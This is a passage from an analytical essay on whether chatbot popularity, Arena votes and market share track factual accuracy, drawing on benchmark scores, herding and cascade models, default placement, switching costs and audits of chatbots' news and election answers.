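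These results count against the simple claim that voters favour inaccurate models. The voters' favourite has the highest net score, and the three models with exact net scores are in the same order on both lists. But three models are too few for a correlation to mean much, since two unrelated rankings would put them in the same order one time in six.

Argon is the more surprising case. It answered fewer than half of these questions correctly and almost none wrongly, so it must have declined or only partly answered at least half of them. Voters still ranked it second. A model evidently doesn't have to bluff to be popular, at least in everyday chat, where users will seldom ask questions this hard and so will seldom be disappointed.

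Accuracy alone gives a different picture. Claude Fable 5.1 knows the most answers of any model on the test, yet voters prefer both Gemini models to it. Whether the voters' order "agrees with the facts" therefore depends on how much a wrong answer should cost. If the models' answers stayed the same, different penalties would give these scores:

| Points deducted per wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
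|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

The two models would tie at a penalty of about 0.54. A student who looks up every answer might reasonably choose Fable, which offers more correct leads. Carbon is safer for the tenant who acts on whatever notice period the chatbot gives. In practice, a model might answer differently if it were told the penalty was nine points.

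The same trade-off appears between two versions of one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly on the first version of the test, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but had a higher hallucination rate, at 72.6% compared with 63.6%. For every thousand questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed level. On Arena the two models are only two points apart.

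### Further down the lists

The first version of AA-Omniscience allows us to compare more models, because many of those Artificial Analysis scored on it are still on Arena. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, has a net score of 26 and ranks tenth on Arena. The table below shows eight such models, each at its best-ranked setting on Arena. GPT-5's score is calculated from its accuracy of 39% and its hallucination rate of 81%.

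| Model | Net score (first version) | Place on Arena, Nov 2026 | Order of release, newest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 9 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 10 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 86 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | between 1 and 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 160 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | −10 | 113 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings match, from 1 for identical to −1 for exactly reversed. For $n$ models whose ranks differ by $d$ it is

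$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Only two pairs of neighbours swap places here, so the rankings match closely, with $\sum d^2 = 4$ and $\rho = 1 - 24/504 = 0.95$.

The correlation probably overstates how well the rankings agree, partly because the table leaves out three models that would lower it. GPT-6 Astra led the first version of the test with a score of 44, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33 and GPT-5.5 scored 20, but none of them is in Arena's top fifteen. If all three rank between 16th and 46th on Arena, the correlation for the eleven models is between 0.78 and 0.94. Most of the eleven also ranked near the top of the test at some point, and the correlation might be weaker among mediocre models.

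The last column of the table suggests a more serious problem, because release order also has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the voters' order. Newer models tend to know more, but they also write better, follow instructions more closely and make fewer reasoning mistakes. Voters who didn't care about facts and just liked more capable models would produce almost the same ranking. Voters prefer Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5, and factuality predicts both preferences while release order predicts neither. But the models in each pair came out within a week of each other, so these pairs are weak evidence that voters reward factuality.

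The disagreement is clearer between two models of different ages. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, did surprisingly well on AA-Omniscience because it abstained more readily than most models. Jackson and colleagues judged it better suited to producing factual answers than Moonshot's much newer Kimi K2 Thinking. Arena's voters rank a fast version of Kimi K2 Thinking 123rd and Llama 3.1 405B 252nd. They may well be right to prefer Kimi for most purposes, but users can't infer from its higher rank that it is the more reliable source of facts.

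### What a correlation can hide

The same data can give a high or a low correlation depending on the range of models. Over all 427 models on Arena, from early chatbots that could barely hold a conversation to the current leaders, almost any two measures of quality will rise together. Someone choosing a chatbot today compares only the best few. If the correlation over the whole range is $r$, and the spread of ratings in a narrower group is a fraction $u$ of the full spread, the correlation within the group is roughly

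$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $u = 0.25$, this gives 0.32. Users would then learn little from a strong overall relationship about which of the leading models is more factual. This applies fairly strongly to the top fifteen models in the Text Arena, which are closely bunched.

This may partly explain why Arena's own audit found only a weak positive correlation between votes and factuality, in contrast to the 0.95 figure. But the audit and AA-Omniscience also measure different things, and they can rank the same models in opposite orders. The audit found Claude Opus 4.5 more factual than Claude Opus 4.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro more factual than Gemini 3 Pro. AA-Omniscience reverses both rankings. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below zero.

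Both results could be correct. AA-Omniscience tests difficult facts one at a time, and the newer models answer more of these questions correctly. The audit averages accuracy over every claim in answers to everyday questions, so a model that does better on difficult facts can still score lower if it includes many details where another model gives only the basics. Voters who preferred Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.5 therefore chose the model that scored higher on AA-Omniscience but lower on the audit.

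Even tests of recall can give very different results for the same model. Gemini 3 Pro came first on FACTS and at one point led AA-Omniscience by net score, answering 54% of questions correctly. Yet its hallucination rate was 88%, which means that when it didn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A user who cared most about admitted ignorance would therefore have rated it among the worst models of its time, even though it was among the best for knowledge.

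The ranking can also change with the subject. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) reported that, at the test's launch, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. A single vote-based ranking could not have matched all of these results. Small changes in the questions also affect the ranking when scores are close. GPT-6 Astra was one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the first version of the test, but Fable is third on version 1.1 and Astra is not in the top three.

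A better test of voters would hold capability constant. A developer could take one model, train or instruct one copy to guess when unsure and another to abstain, and enter both on Arena under different code names. The copies would know the same facts and write in the same style, so any gap between their ratings would show how much voters prefer guessing or abstaining. Developers could already run this experiment through Arena's private testing, but the result would be most useful to the public if they published it.

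## How people copy each other's choice of model

An Arena voter compares two answers without knowing what anyone else thought of them. People choosing a chatbot for daily use usually know something about other people's choices, because they hear what colleagues use or see which model tops a ranking. Economists call it herding when people choose what others choose, for whatever reason. Herding matters for factuality because even a million users are weak evidence that a model is good if most of them copied someone else.

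*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains herding as a cascade in which each person rationally ignores their own evidence and copies those before them, because the earlier choices seem to reflect better evidence. This explanation doesn't require any of the usual ones the paper lists, which are that groups punish people who deviate, that a product becomes more useful as others adopt it, that people like to conform, and that earlier users tell later ones what they learned.

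Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached a similar result independently and illustrated it with an example. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also gets a private hint and can see where earlier people went. All the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the person with the only hint for A chooses first and goes to A.

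The second person can infer that the first hint favoured A. That hint cancels out her own for B, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All hundred people eat at A, although the hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own hint, the third would have known of two hints for B, including his own, and only one for A. He would have chosen B, and so would everyone after him. Banerjee calls the harm she does to later people by following the first person a herd externality.

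### How often the crowd settles on the worse model

Bikhchandani and his co-authors worked out how often a cascade goes wrong. Suppose one of two chatbots is more accurate, and each is equally likely to be the better one. People choose in turn. Before choosing, each person runs a short private trial, which points to the more accurate chatbot with probability $p > 1/2$. They see earlier choices but not the trials behind them, and they toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

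The first person follows her own trial. If the second person's trial agrees with her choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two trials cancel out and he tosses the coin. The chance that both choose the more accurate chatbot is therefore

$$p\left(p + \frac{1-p}{2}\right) = \frac{p(p+1)}{2}$$

and the same reasoning gives the other outcomes:

| First two choices | Probability | If $p = 0.6$ |
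|---|---|---|
| Both right | $p(p+1)/2$ | 48% |
| Both wrong | $(1-p)(2-p)/2$ | 28% |
| One right, one wrong | $p(1-p)$ | 24% |

If the first two people agree, a cascade begins. The third person knows that the first trial favoured the chatbot they chose and that the second probably did too. That evidence outweighs her own trial, so she copies them whatever she found. The fourth person therefore learns nothing about her trial from her choice, faces the same decision, and also copies. If the first two people disagree, their trials cancel out, and the third person chooses as if she were the first.

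The process repeats until a pair agrees, so the long-run chance of a correct cascade is the chance that a pair is right divided by the chance that it agrees:

$$\frac{p(p+1)/2}{1-p(1-p)} = \frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

At $p = 0.6$, the crowd settles on the more accurate chatbot with probability 0.48/0.76, or about 63%, and on the less accurate one the other 37% of the time. Someone who relied only on their own single trial would be right 60% of the time, so copying adds only three percentage points, however large the crowd. On average, the cascade begins after fewer than three people, and later trials have no effect on what anyone chooses.

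The same trials would be worth far more if people chose independently and somebody then counted the choices:

| How often one trial is right | A copying crowd settles on the more accurate chatbot | The majority of 101 independent choosers is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 84% |
| 60% | 63% | 98% |
| 70% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 86% | over 99.9% |

The chance of a correct cascade depends partly on the coin toss. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), instead assumes that undecided people follow their own trial. Each choice before the cascade then reveals exactly what that person's trial showed, and the chance of a correct cascade becomes $p^2/(p^2+(1-p)^2)$, or 69% at $p = 0.6$.

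Other assumptions matter more. According to the survey, the crowd will eventually make the right choice if people occasionally receive almost conclusive evidence, because someone with such evidence will follow it even after many others have chosen differently. A housing lawyer who tests both chatbots on notice periods might have such evidence. Observers also learn more when people can divide their work between chatbots, say 70% to one and 30% to the other, than when they can only pick one.

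### How public evidence breaks a cascade

Cascades start easily and break easily. In the example with $p = 0.6$, people in a cascade think the crowd's favourite has a 63% chance of being the more accurate chatbot (odds of 12 to 7). If somebody then publishes a test that is no more reliable than one person's trial, and it favours the other chatbot, the odds drop to 8 to 7. The next person whose own trial also favours the other chatbot will put the favourite's chances at 43% and switch. Even if a million people had joined the cascade, one weak test would make newcomers rely on their own trials again, because those million people had added no evidence.

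Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much repeated public evidence helps. When private trials are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86% if an average of one further trial becomes public over the thousand choices, and to 98% if an average of ten do.

Public evidence that arrives before anyone has chosen can leave some later people worse off, because the first choices then reveal less about what the early choosers know. A rough benchmark result published on the day of a model's release could therefore start a cascade.

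A cascade may have broken in a New Mexico village where 84 farmers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. None grew it in 1945 and 60% did in 1947, but by 1949 the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. They could discover this by eating the corn, but most users can't discover a chatbot's false claims just by using it, so the evidence that breaks a cascade would have to come from published tests, such as AA-Omniscience or Arena's audit.

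### Blind votes and visible rankings

Arena's voting is blind and no voter can see how others voted, so its preference votes are not a cascade. Banerjee found that a population can do better overall if the first people to choose cannot see each other's choices, because everyone after them can then learn from many independent judgments.

But independent votes help only if voters are right more often than wrong. If each voter has a 45% chance of picking the more accurate model, perhaps because the less accurate one writes better, the majority of 101 voters will be right only 16% of the time. Blind voting prevents copying, but it doesn't correct a bias that most voters share.

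Someone who picks a model because it ranks first on Arena is copying other people, but copying thousands of independent votes is much more sensible than copying two early customers. The votes are good evidence of which answers people like, but a user who treats them as evidence of accuracy will be misled whenever people prefer the less accurate answer.

A cascade can start when people copy those who followed the ranking. Bikhchandani and his co-authors point out that people don't need to see every earlier choice, since a summary such as total sales is enough. If 1,000 companies adopt a model because it ranks first, a newcomer might mistake this for 1,000 successful trials, but the adoptions add no evidence beyond the ranking. Copying can also greatly magnify small differences. The leading model in November would be expected to win only 51 of 100 votes against the second, but if everyone chose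 the top model, it would get all the users.

### Music Lab and self-correction

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known experiment on copying in a market. On a website, Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download those they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

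Popular songs had a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and a song's success varied from world to world. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity, as a leaderboard does, than when it arranged them at random. The best songs, judged by their popularity among the independent choosers, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Salganik and colleagues describe this as similar to an information cascade but not identical, because participants could listen to as many songs as they liked and did not have to choose between two options.

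In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) let songs' download counts build up, then showed participants reversed counts, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed both experiments and drew a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that a worse option can stay ahead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as earlier people did:

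$$P(\text{next person chooses A}) \ge \text{A's share of earlier choices}$$

In his example, only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first people chose it. If newcomers give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of them choose A. Although that is a majority, it lowers A's overall share, so later newcomers feel less pressure to choose A and fewer of them do. Eventually most people choose B.

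How long this takes depends heavily on how much people copy. Suppose that a newcomer chooses A with probability $(1-k)q + ks$, where $q$ is the share who would choose A on their own, $s$ is A's current share and $k$ is the weight that people give to the crowd. For any $k$ below 1, A's share drifts back towards $q$, but the gap between them shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-(1-k)}$, where $n$ is the total number of choices so far. If A starts with 95 of the first 100 choices and $q$ is 15%, B catches up after roughly this many choices:

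| Weight given to the crowd | Total choices before B draws level |
|---|---|
| 50% | 520 |
| 80% | 6,200 |
| 90% | 390,000 |

Developers may replace both models before a strongly influenced crowd has corrected itself.

The experiments that van de Rijt reviewed suggest that people usually give the crowd too little weight for an error to last. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People agreed with the actors 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time if one person before them had answered correctly. In a laboratory version of the cascade model, when about 90% of the earlier guesses people saw were wrong, they followed the majority 77% of the time, although the theory predicts that they should always copy a large majority. In 15 of the 16 worlds across Music Lab's two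 runs, popularity moved closer to the independent ranking during the experiment. After Salganik and Watts reversed the counts, the worse songs' false lead shrank in every pair of songs that van de Rijt could test.

Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with 5,068 people, who answered seven questions with two options each. He gave the less popular option a false lead of about 93% to 7%. The better option, again meaning the one most people chose independently, overtook it in all seven cases.

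In another version of this experiment, participants could choose only among options that two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen, so a popular option also got more exposure. The worse option kept its majority on two of the seven questions. Another question, a visual puzzle with a correct answer, was the closest of the seven to a test of truth. The share of people who got it wrong was 31% when they answered alone, 34% with the false lead, and 41% when popularity also determined exposure. The chatbot market resembles this version in one respect, since people hear more about popular products and may find one already installed on their phone.

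Even when self-correction works, it only brings a crowd back to what people would have chosen on their own. For songs, that is a reasonable definition of quality, but a chatbot's accuracy does not depend on what people prefer. In the earlier example in which users detected only 10% of errors, the less accurate model won 53% of votes from people who judged for themselves, so a crowd that corrected itself perfectly would return to that model.

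### Evidence from people choosing AI

Four studies look at how people choose AI models or decide to adopt AI, but none of them measured whether the models were truthful.

Two of the studies concern Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for others to download. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested the site's 500 most downloaded sentiment analysis models, which label text as positive, negative or neutral. The correlation between a model's download rank and its performance was never above 0.27 on tweets, product reviews, financial news or a new set of Reddit comments, and on the hardest tweets it was too small to distinguish from chance. After the researchers trained the models further on tweets or reviews, the correlation mostly turned slightly negative.

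Downloads were much more closely related to documentation, with a correlation of 0.62 between a model's download rank and how completely its developers had described it. People may favor a thorough description because they can see it at once, much as Arena's voters favor formatting. But developers may also document models more thoroughly when they are already popular.

Kadasi and colleagues suspect that popular models attract downloads because they are popular, but their data can't show this. Some people choose a model because they need a specialised one. The twelfth most downloaded model ranked only 266th on the easier tweets, but it was built for German and the tweets were in English. The top 100 models received more than 99.99% of all downloads, so chance may largely have decided the order of the other 400. The study shows that popularity is a poor guide to performance, whether or not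 people copied each other.

*The Influence of Leaderboard and Trial Space on Large Language Model Popularity* (2024) tracked more than 9,000 language models on Hugging Face. It found that models became more popular when they appeared on a leaderboard, and when visitors could try them on the site. The size of these effects depended on the type of model and how well its developers maintained it. Rankings evidently influence what people choose, but people may be learning from them as well as copying, since a leaderboard can contain information about quality. The effect of trials is not evidence of copying, because people who try a model can judge it for themselves.

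The clearest evidence that people respond to others' choices comes from a study of parents. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay to give their child a three-month, $60 subscription to a leading AI model. Parents gave a price for each of four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. A few would receive the subscription or a cash bonus depending on their answers, so they had a reason to be honest. Parents were willing to pay over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

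This was probably because the parents worried that their child would fall behind, not because they took other families' choices as evidence of quality. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told some parents that 40% of teenagers used AI and others that 80% did, and the two groups' opinions of the product's quality did not differ significantly. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to social pressure, which makes it herding but not an information cascade.

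Social pressure can persist despite evidence that would end a cascade. Some of the parents also read about a field experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later did nearly 20% worse on a test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, and 57% said they would prefer that no students used it, compared with 44% of the others. Yet they were willing to pay just as much for it. If similar pressure kept people on a particular chatbot, publishing its error rate might change their opinion of it without changing what they used. However, the experiment with parents concerned whether to adopt AI at all, and a child who uses a less popular chatbot need not fall behind.

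Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox*, the only one of the four studies to ask people directly how they choose between language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew. One researcher said 90% of their use came from recommendations. Several waited for others to adopt a new model before trying it themselves, the behaviour most likely to produce a cascade.

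The title refers to the finding that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. The interviews only partly support this, because five had barely heard of leaderboards before and only three described using them to narrow down their options. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes to those based on fixed tests, partly because developers can train a model to do well on a fixed test. The participants were all recruited through one university department and its contacts, so with only eight of them, these numbers are weak evidence about researchers in general.

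A recommendation can carry more information than a visible choice, because the person giving it can explain it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their survey that if people could see each other's private evidence as well as their choices, the crowd would almost certainly end up choosing correctly. A researcher shares such evidence by saying "it invented two references last week", but not by saying "everyone in the lab uses it", which only reports a choice. Sadeghi and colleagues did not record which kind of recommendation their participants received. Some participants asked for leaderboards to show how often models hallucinate, which suggests that their colleagues had not told them.

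## What decides market share

Recommendations and rankings influence people who are choosing a chatbot, but many people simply use the assistant that came with their phone or the one their employer pays for. A chatbot's market share (its share of all chatbot use) therefore depends on much besides its answers.

### Defaults

A default is what people get if they do nothing. Google can install Gemini on Android phones and build it into the Chrome browser, and Microsoft can build Copilot into Windows and its office software.

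In the example of undetected errors, model A gets 8% of its claims wrong and model B 15%, but B has the more attractive style. Suppose a phone maker installs B, 70% of the phone's buyers use whatever model it came with, and the other 30% compare the two models first. If those who compare detect no errors, 45% of them choose A, which gives A 13.5% of the market. If they detect every error, 58.4% choose A, and its market share is 17.5%. Perfect detection therefore adds four percentage points to A's share, while replacing B as the installed model would add 70.

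A phone maker could install the more accurate of two models by default, and most buyers would then get it without considering accuracy. A default moves the choice of model from millions of users to whoever sets the default, so it matters whether whoever sets it tests models for accuracy, as some professional buyers do.

Figures for Gemini suggest that defaults have a large effect. Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* attributes most of the app's adoption to its installation on Android devices. According to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), just over 100 million of those people use it on iOS, the iPhone's operating system. That is about a tenth, well below the iPhone's share of the world's smartphones. But iPhone owners differ from Android owners in income and country, and some people use Gemini only on a computer,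 so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the default.

### Price, brand and features

Most people pay nothing for a chatbot. When ChatGPT had a little over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI counted just over 50 million subscribers. Users choosing among free products cannot use price to find the more accurate one. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a price premium makes a reputation worth protecting, but a developer cannot charge most of its users that premium. It has to recover the cost of better accuracy from subscribers, advertisers or businesses. Businesses provided more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue at that time. Their employees add to a product's market share whether or not they would have chosen it themselves.

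Brand matters too. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed people in six countries and found that 29% said they trusted ChatGPT and 18% said they trusted Gemini. Familiarity may explain much of this gap, since someone who has never used Gemini has little reason to say they trust it.

People also adopt AI apps for features unrelated to factual accuracy. Google credited its image generator, Nano Banana, with bringing 23 million new users to the Gemini app (9to5Google, 2025). Someone who uses the app only to make images will not leave because it is wrong about tenancy law.

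### Switching costs

A chatbot that stores a user's projects, preferences and past conversations becomes more useful over time, and a rival starts with none of that information. Reeves (2026) argues in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that ChatGPT keeps users partly because the conversation adapts to their preferences.

Even a small switching cost can outweigh better accuracy if users miss most errors. Suppose a user relies on 100 claims a month from model B, and model A would give seven fewer false ones. If each false claim costs the user 50 cents, A is worth $3.50 more a month. If switching takes an evening that the user values at $30, it pays for itself in about nine months. But a user who notices only a tenth of the errors sees a benefit of 35 cents a month, so switching appears to take about seven years to pay off.

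Leaving a chatbot is still easier than leaving a bank. Many people can start using a second chatbot for free while keeping the first, and take factual questions to whichever they find more reliable. Market shares can then shift gradually even if nobody gives up their first chatbot.

### Increasing returns

Some products become more attractive as more people use them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Katz and Shapiro distinguished several ways this happens. A telephone is worth more when more people own one, because there are more people to call. A popular computer is worth more because programmers write more software for it.

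A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, but this is much less true of a chatbot, since one person's use of Gemini doesn't help a tenant who asks it about a notice period. Chatbots do share some of the computer's advantage, which is that more users attract more compatible software. Google says Gemini can carry out actions in more than 40 popular apps, and app makers have more reason to support an assistant with a billion users than one with a million. A developer with more users also collects more feedback for training.

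In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer's net benefit from a product is

$$r + v(y^e) - p$$

where $r$ is the product's basic value to that buyer, $p$ its price, and $v(y^e)$ the extra value of a network that the buyer expects to reach size $y^e$. Because buyers act on expectations, a product can win mainly because people expect it to win. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose making their products compatible with others. For chatbots, the closest thing to compatibility would be letting users carry their stored history to a rival.

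Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* how chance can decide such a contest. Customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer one technology and half the other, and each technology becomes more attractive with every customer it gains. Suppose that chatbot A is more accurate and chatbot B better written. People who prefer B's style choose A anyway once A is 40 customers ahead, because A's larger following then matters more to them. People who prefer accuracy feel more strongly and hold out until B is 60 ahead. As soon as either chatbot reaches the required lead, every later customer chooses it. The lead is a random walk that starts at zero, so the chance that A wins is

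$$\frac{60}{60+40} = 60\%$$

The less accurate chatbot therefore takes the whole market four times in ten. Unlike an information cascade, this can happen without anyone misjudging the products, because earlier customers actually improve the leading product for later ones.

The model fits chatbots only loosely. Its customers choose a product permanently, while chatbot users can switch. The contest above also lasts for 2,400 customers on average, and would last far longer if each customer added less to a product's appeal. ChatGPT's early lead has not locked in the market so far. US media outlets cited by CTV News reported that OpenAI reached one billion active users later in 2026 than it had expected, after competition increased.

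### How many people use ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of 29 September. Google announced in August that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, and its parent company, Alphabet, repeated the figure in October. Google (2025) had reported just over 650 million a year earlier.

These figures measure different things. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month counts as a monthly user every month but as a weekly user in only about one week in four. One billion monthly users could therefore mean from about 230 million weekly users, if everyone came once a month, to one billion, if everyone came every week. OpenAI's monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion, so OpenAI is probably ahead, but these two numbers are not enough to calculate its lead.

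The companies also count different products. OpenAI's total covers all its users. 9to5Google took Google's 2025 figure to cover only the separate Gemini app, not the Gemini features in other Google products.

User counts also don't measure how much each person uses a product. When OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, it also said that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. If that app was Gemini, as seems likely, the gap in usage was much larger than the gap in users.

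Gemini's growth did not depend on having the best model. It reached a billion users while its next flagship model was overdue and after rivals had released models that many considered more powerful, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*. The newspaper called Google's audience the company's main asset.

### The audit of news answers by European broadcasters

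Several organisations have tested the chatbots that ordinary people use, which may behave differently from the underlying models in Arena or AA-Omniscience. One of the largest of these audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questto the free versions of four chatbots, in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the chatbot attributed to the broadcaster opinions it had not expressed.

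They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers:

| Product | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |

The 45% includes answers with significant sourcing problems, the most common kind, and a correct answer could have one if its link was missing or irrelevant. Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, such as naming Pope Francis as the current pope a month after his death. All four products fell between 18% and 22% on this measure. With about 675 answers from each product, a gap of four percentage points is too small to distinguish from chance by the usual standard. ChatGPT's lead over Gemini in public trust that year therefore didn't reflect noticeably better accuracy on news.

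The broadcasters are an interested party because chatbots compete with them for readers and use their reporting. They also asked the chatbots to use the broadcasters' articles where possible, which most users would not do. That instruction probably affected the sourcing results more than the accuracy results.

The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four products six months earlier. Between its two sets of answers, the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini improved most, from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The comparison is rough, partly because the BBC had used paid versions of some products in the first test. But it makes it harder to argue that Gemini grew despite poor accuracy, since its accuracy had improved before it gained those users.

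The EBU said in its 2025 press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered the EBU's July 2026 appeal for AI regulation, still relied on the 2025 results.

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat false stories. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ten leading chatbots returned false claims in 35% of NewsGuard's tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the company tests claims in the month when they are spreading. This makes the test demanding, because reliable sources may not yet have debunked the claims.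 The rate is therefore weak evidence of how chatbots answer ordinary questions.

Chatbots made false claims on 18% of questions in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, partly because they answered more often. The EBU report quotes NewsGuard's finding that they declined 31% of questions in 2024 and none in 2025. In 2024, then, 26% of the answers they gave contained false claims (18 of every 69). If they had answered the remaining questions just as reliably, the overall rate would have risen from 18% to 26%. The rest of the rise, to 35%, must have come from less reliable answers or from questions that were harder than those they had answered before. Users who dislike refusals got products that no longer refused but made false claims more often.

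A later test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR was more favourable. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states, and did better than traditional search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, but still rejected the false stories more often than not. People who switch from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore get more accurate answers to such questions, even if they switch for convenience.

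### Tests of voting answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had a consultancy put common voter questions to seven AI products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers more than 150,000 answers. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained wrong or outdated information, including 5.9% that could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step.

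The products differed much more than in the EBU study. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four, and ChatGPT to one in ten. In NPR's November article on the test, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. Anthropic's models rank near the top of both Arena and AA-Omniscience, so a model's rank on those lists is a poor guide to how accurately the product answers voting questions.

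Other audits before the election counted errors differently:

- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found 29% of answers to general questions in English incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of these were merely incomplete or unclear. The institute considered 12% of all answers potentially misleading to voters. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day.
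- Forum AI, which has experts judge chatbots' answers, found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
- Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the United States. In 48% of cases the chatbot failed to say which congressional district the address was in. Many errors came from websites that themselves appeared to be partly AI-written.

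Audits of chatbots' election answers have reported error rates of 6%, 12%, 14% and 36%. The rates differ because the audits used different questions, tested different products and counted different things as errors, so products can't be meaningfully ranked across these audits.

### Comparing use with accuracy

The audits show no consistent relation between popularity and accuracy. ChatGPT, the most used product, did better on voting questions than the less popular Claude and Copilot, which is what we would expect if users selected for accuracy. In the EBU study, Gemini had by far the most problems overall, and its audience has since grown by more than half. But the four products were about equally accurate in that study, so Gemini's growth does not show whether users care about accuracy.

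There are also too few products to separate the effect of accuracy on market share from the effects of other factors. Gemini differs from ChatGPT in its default placement, brand, price plans, features and languages as well as in its errors. Developers have replaced the models since 2025, so most of Gemini's new users never used the version that the EBU tested.

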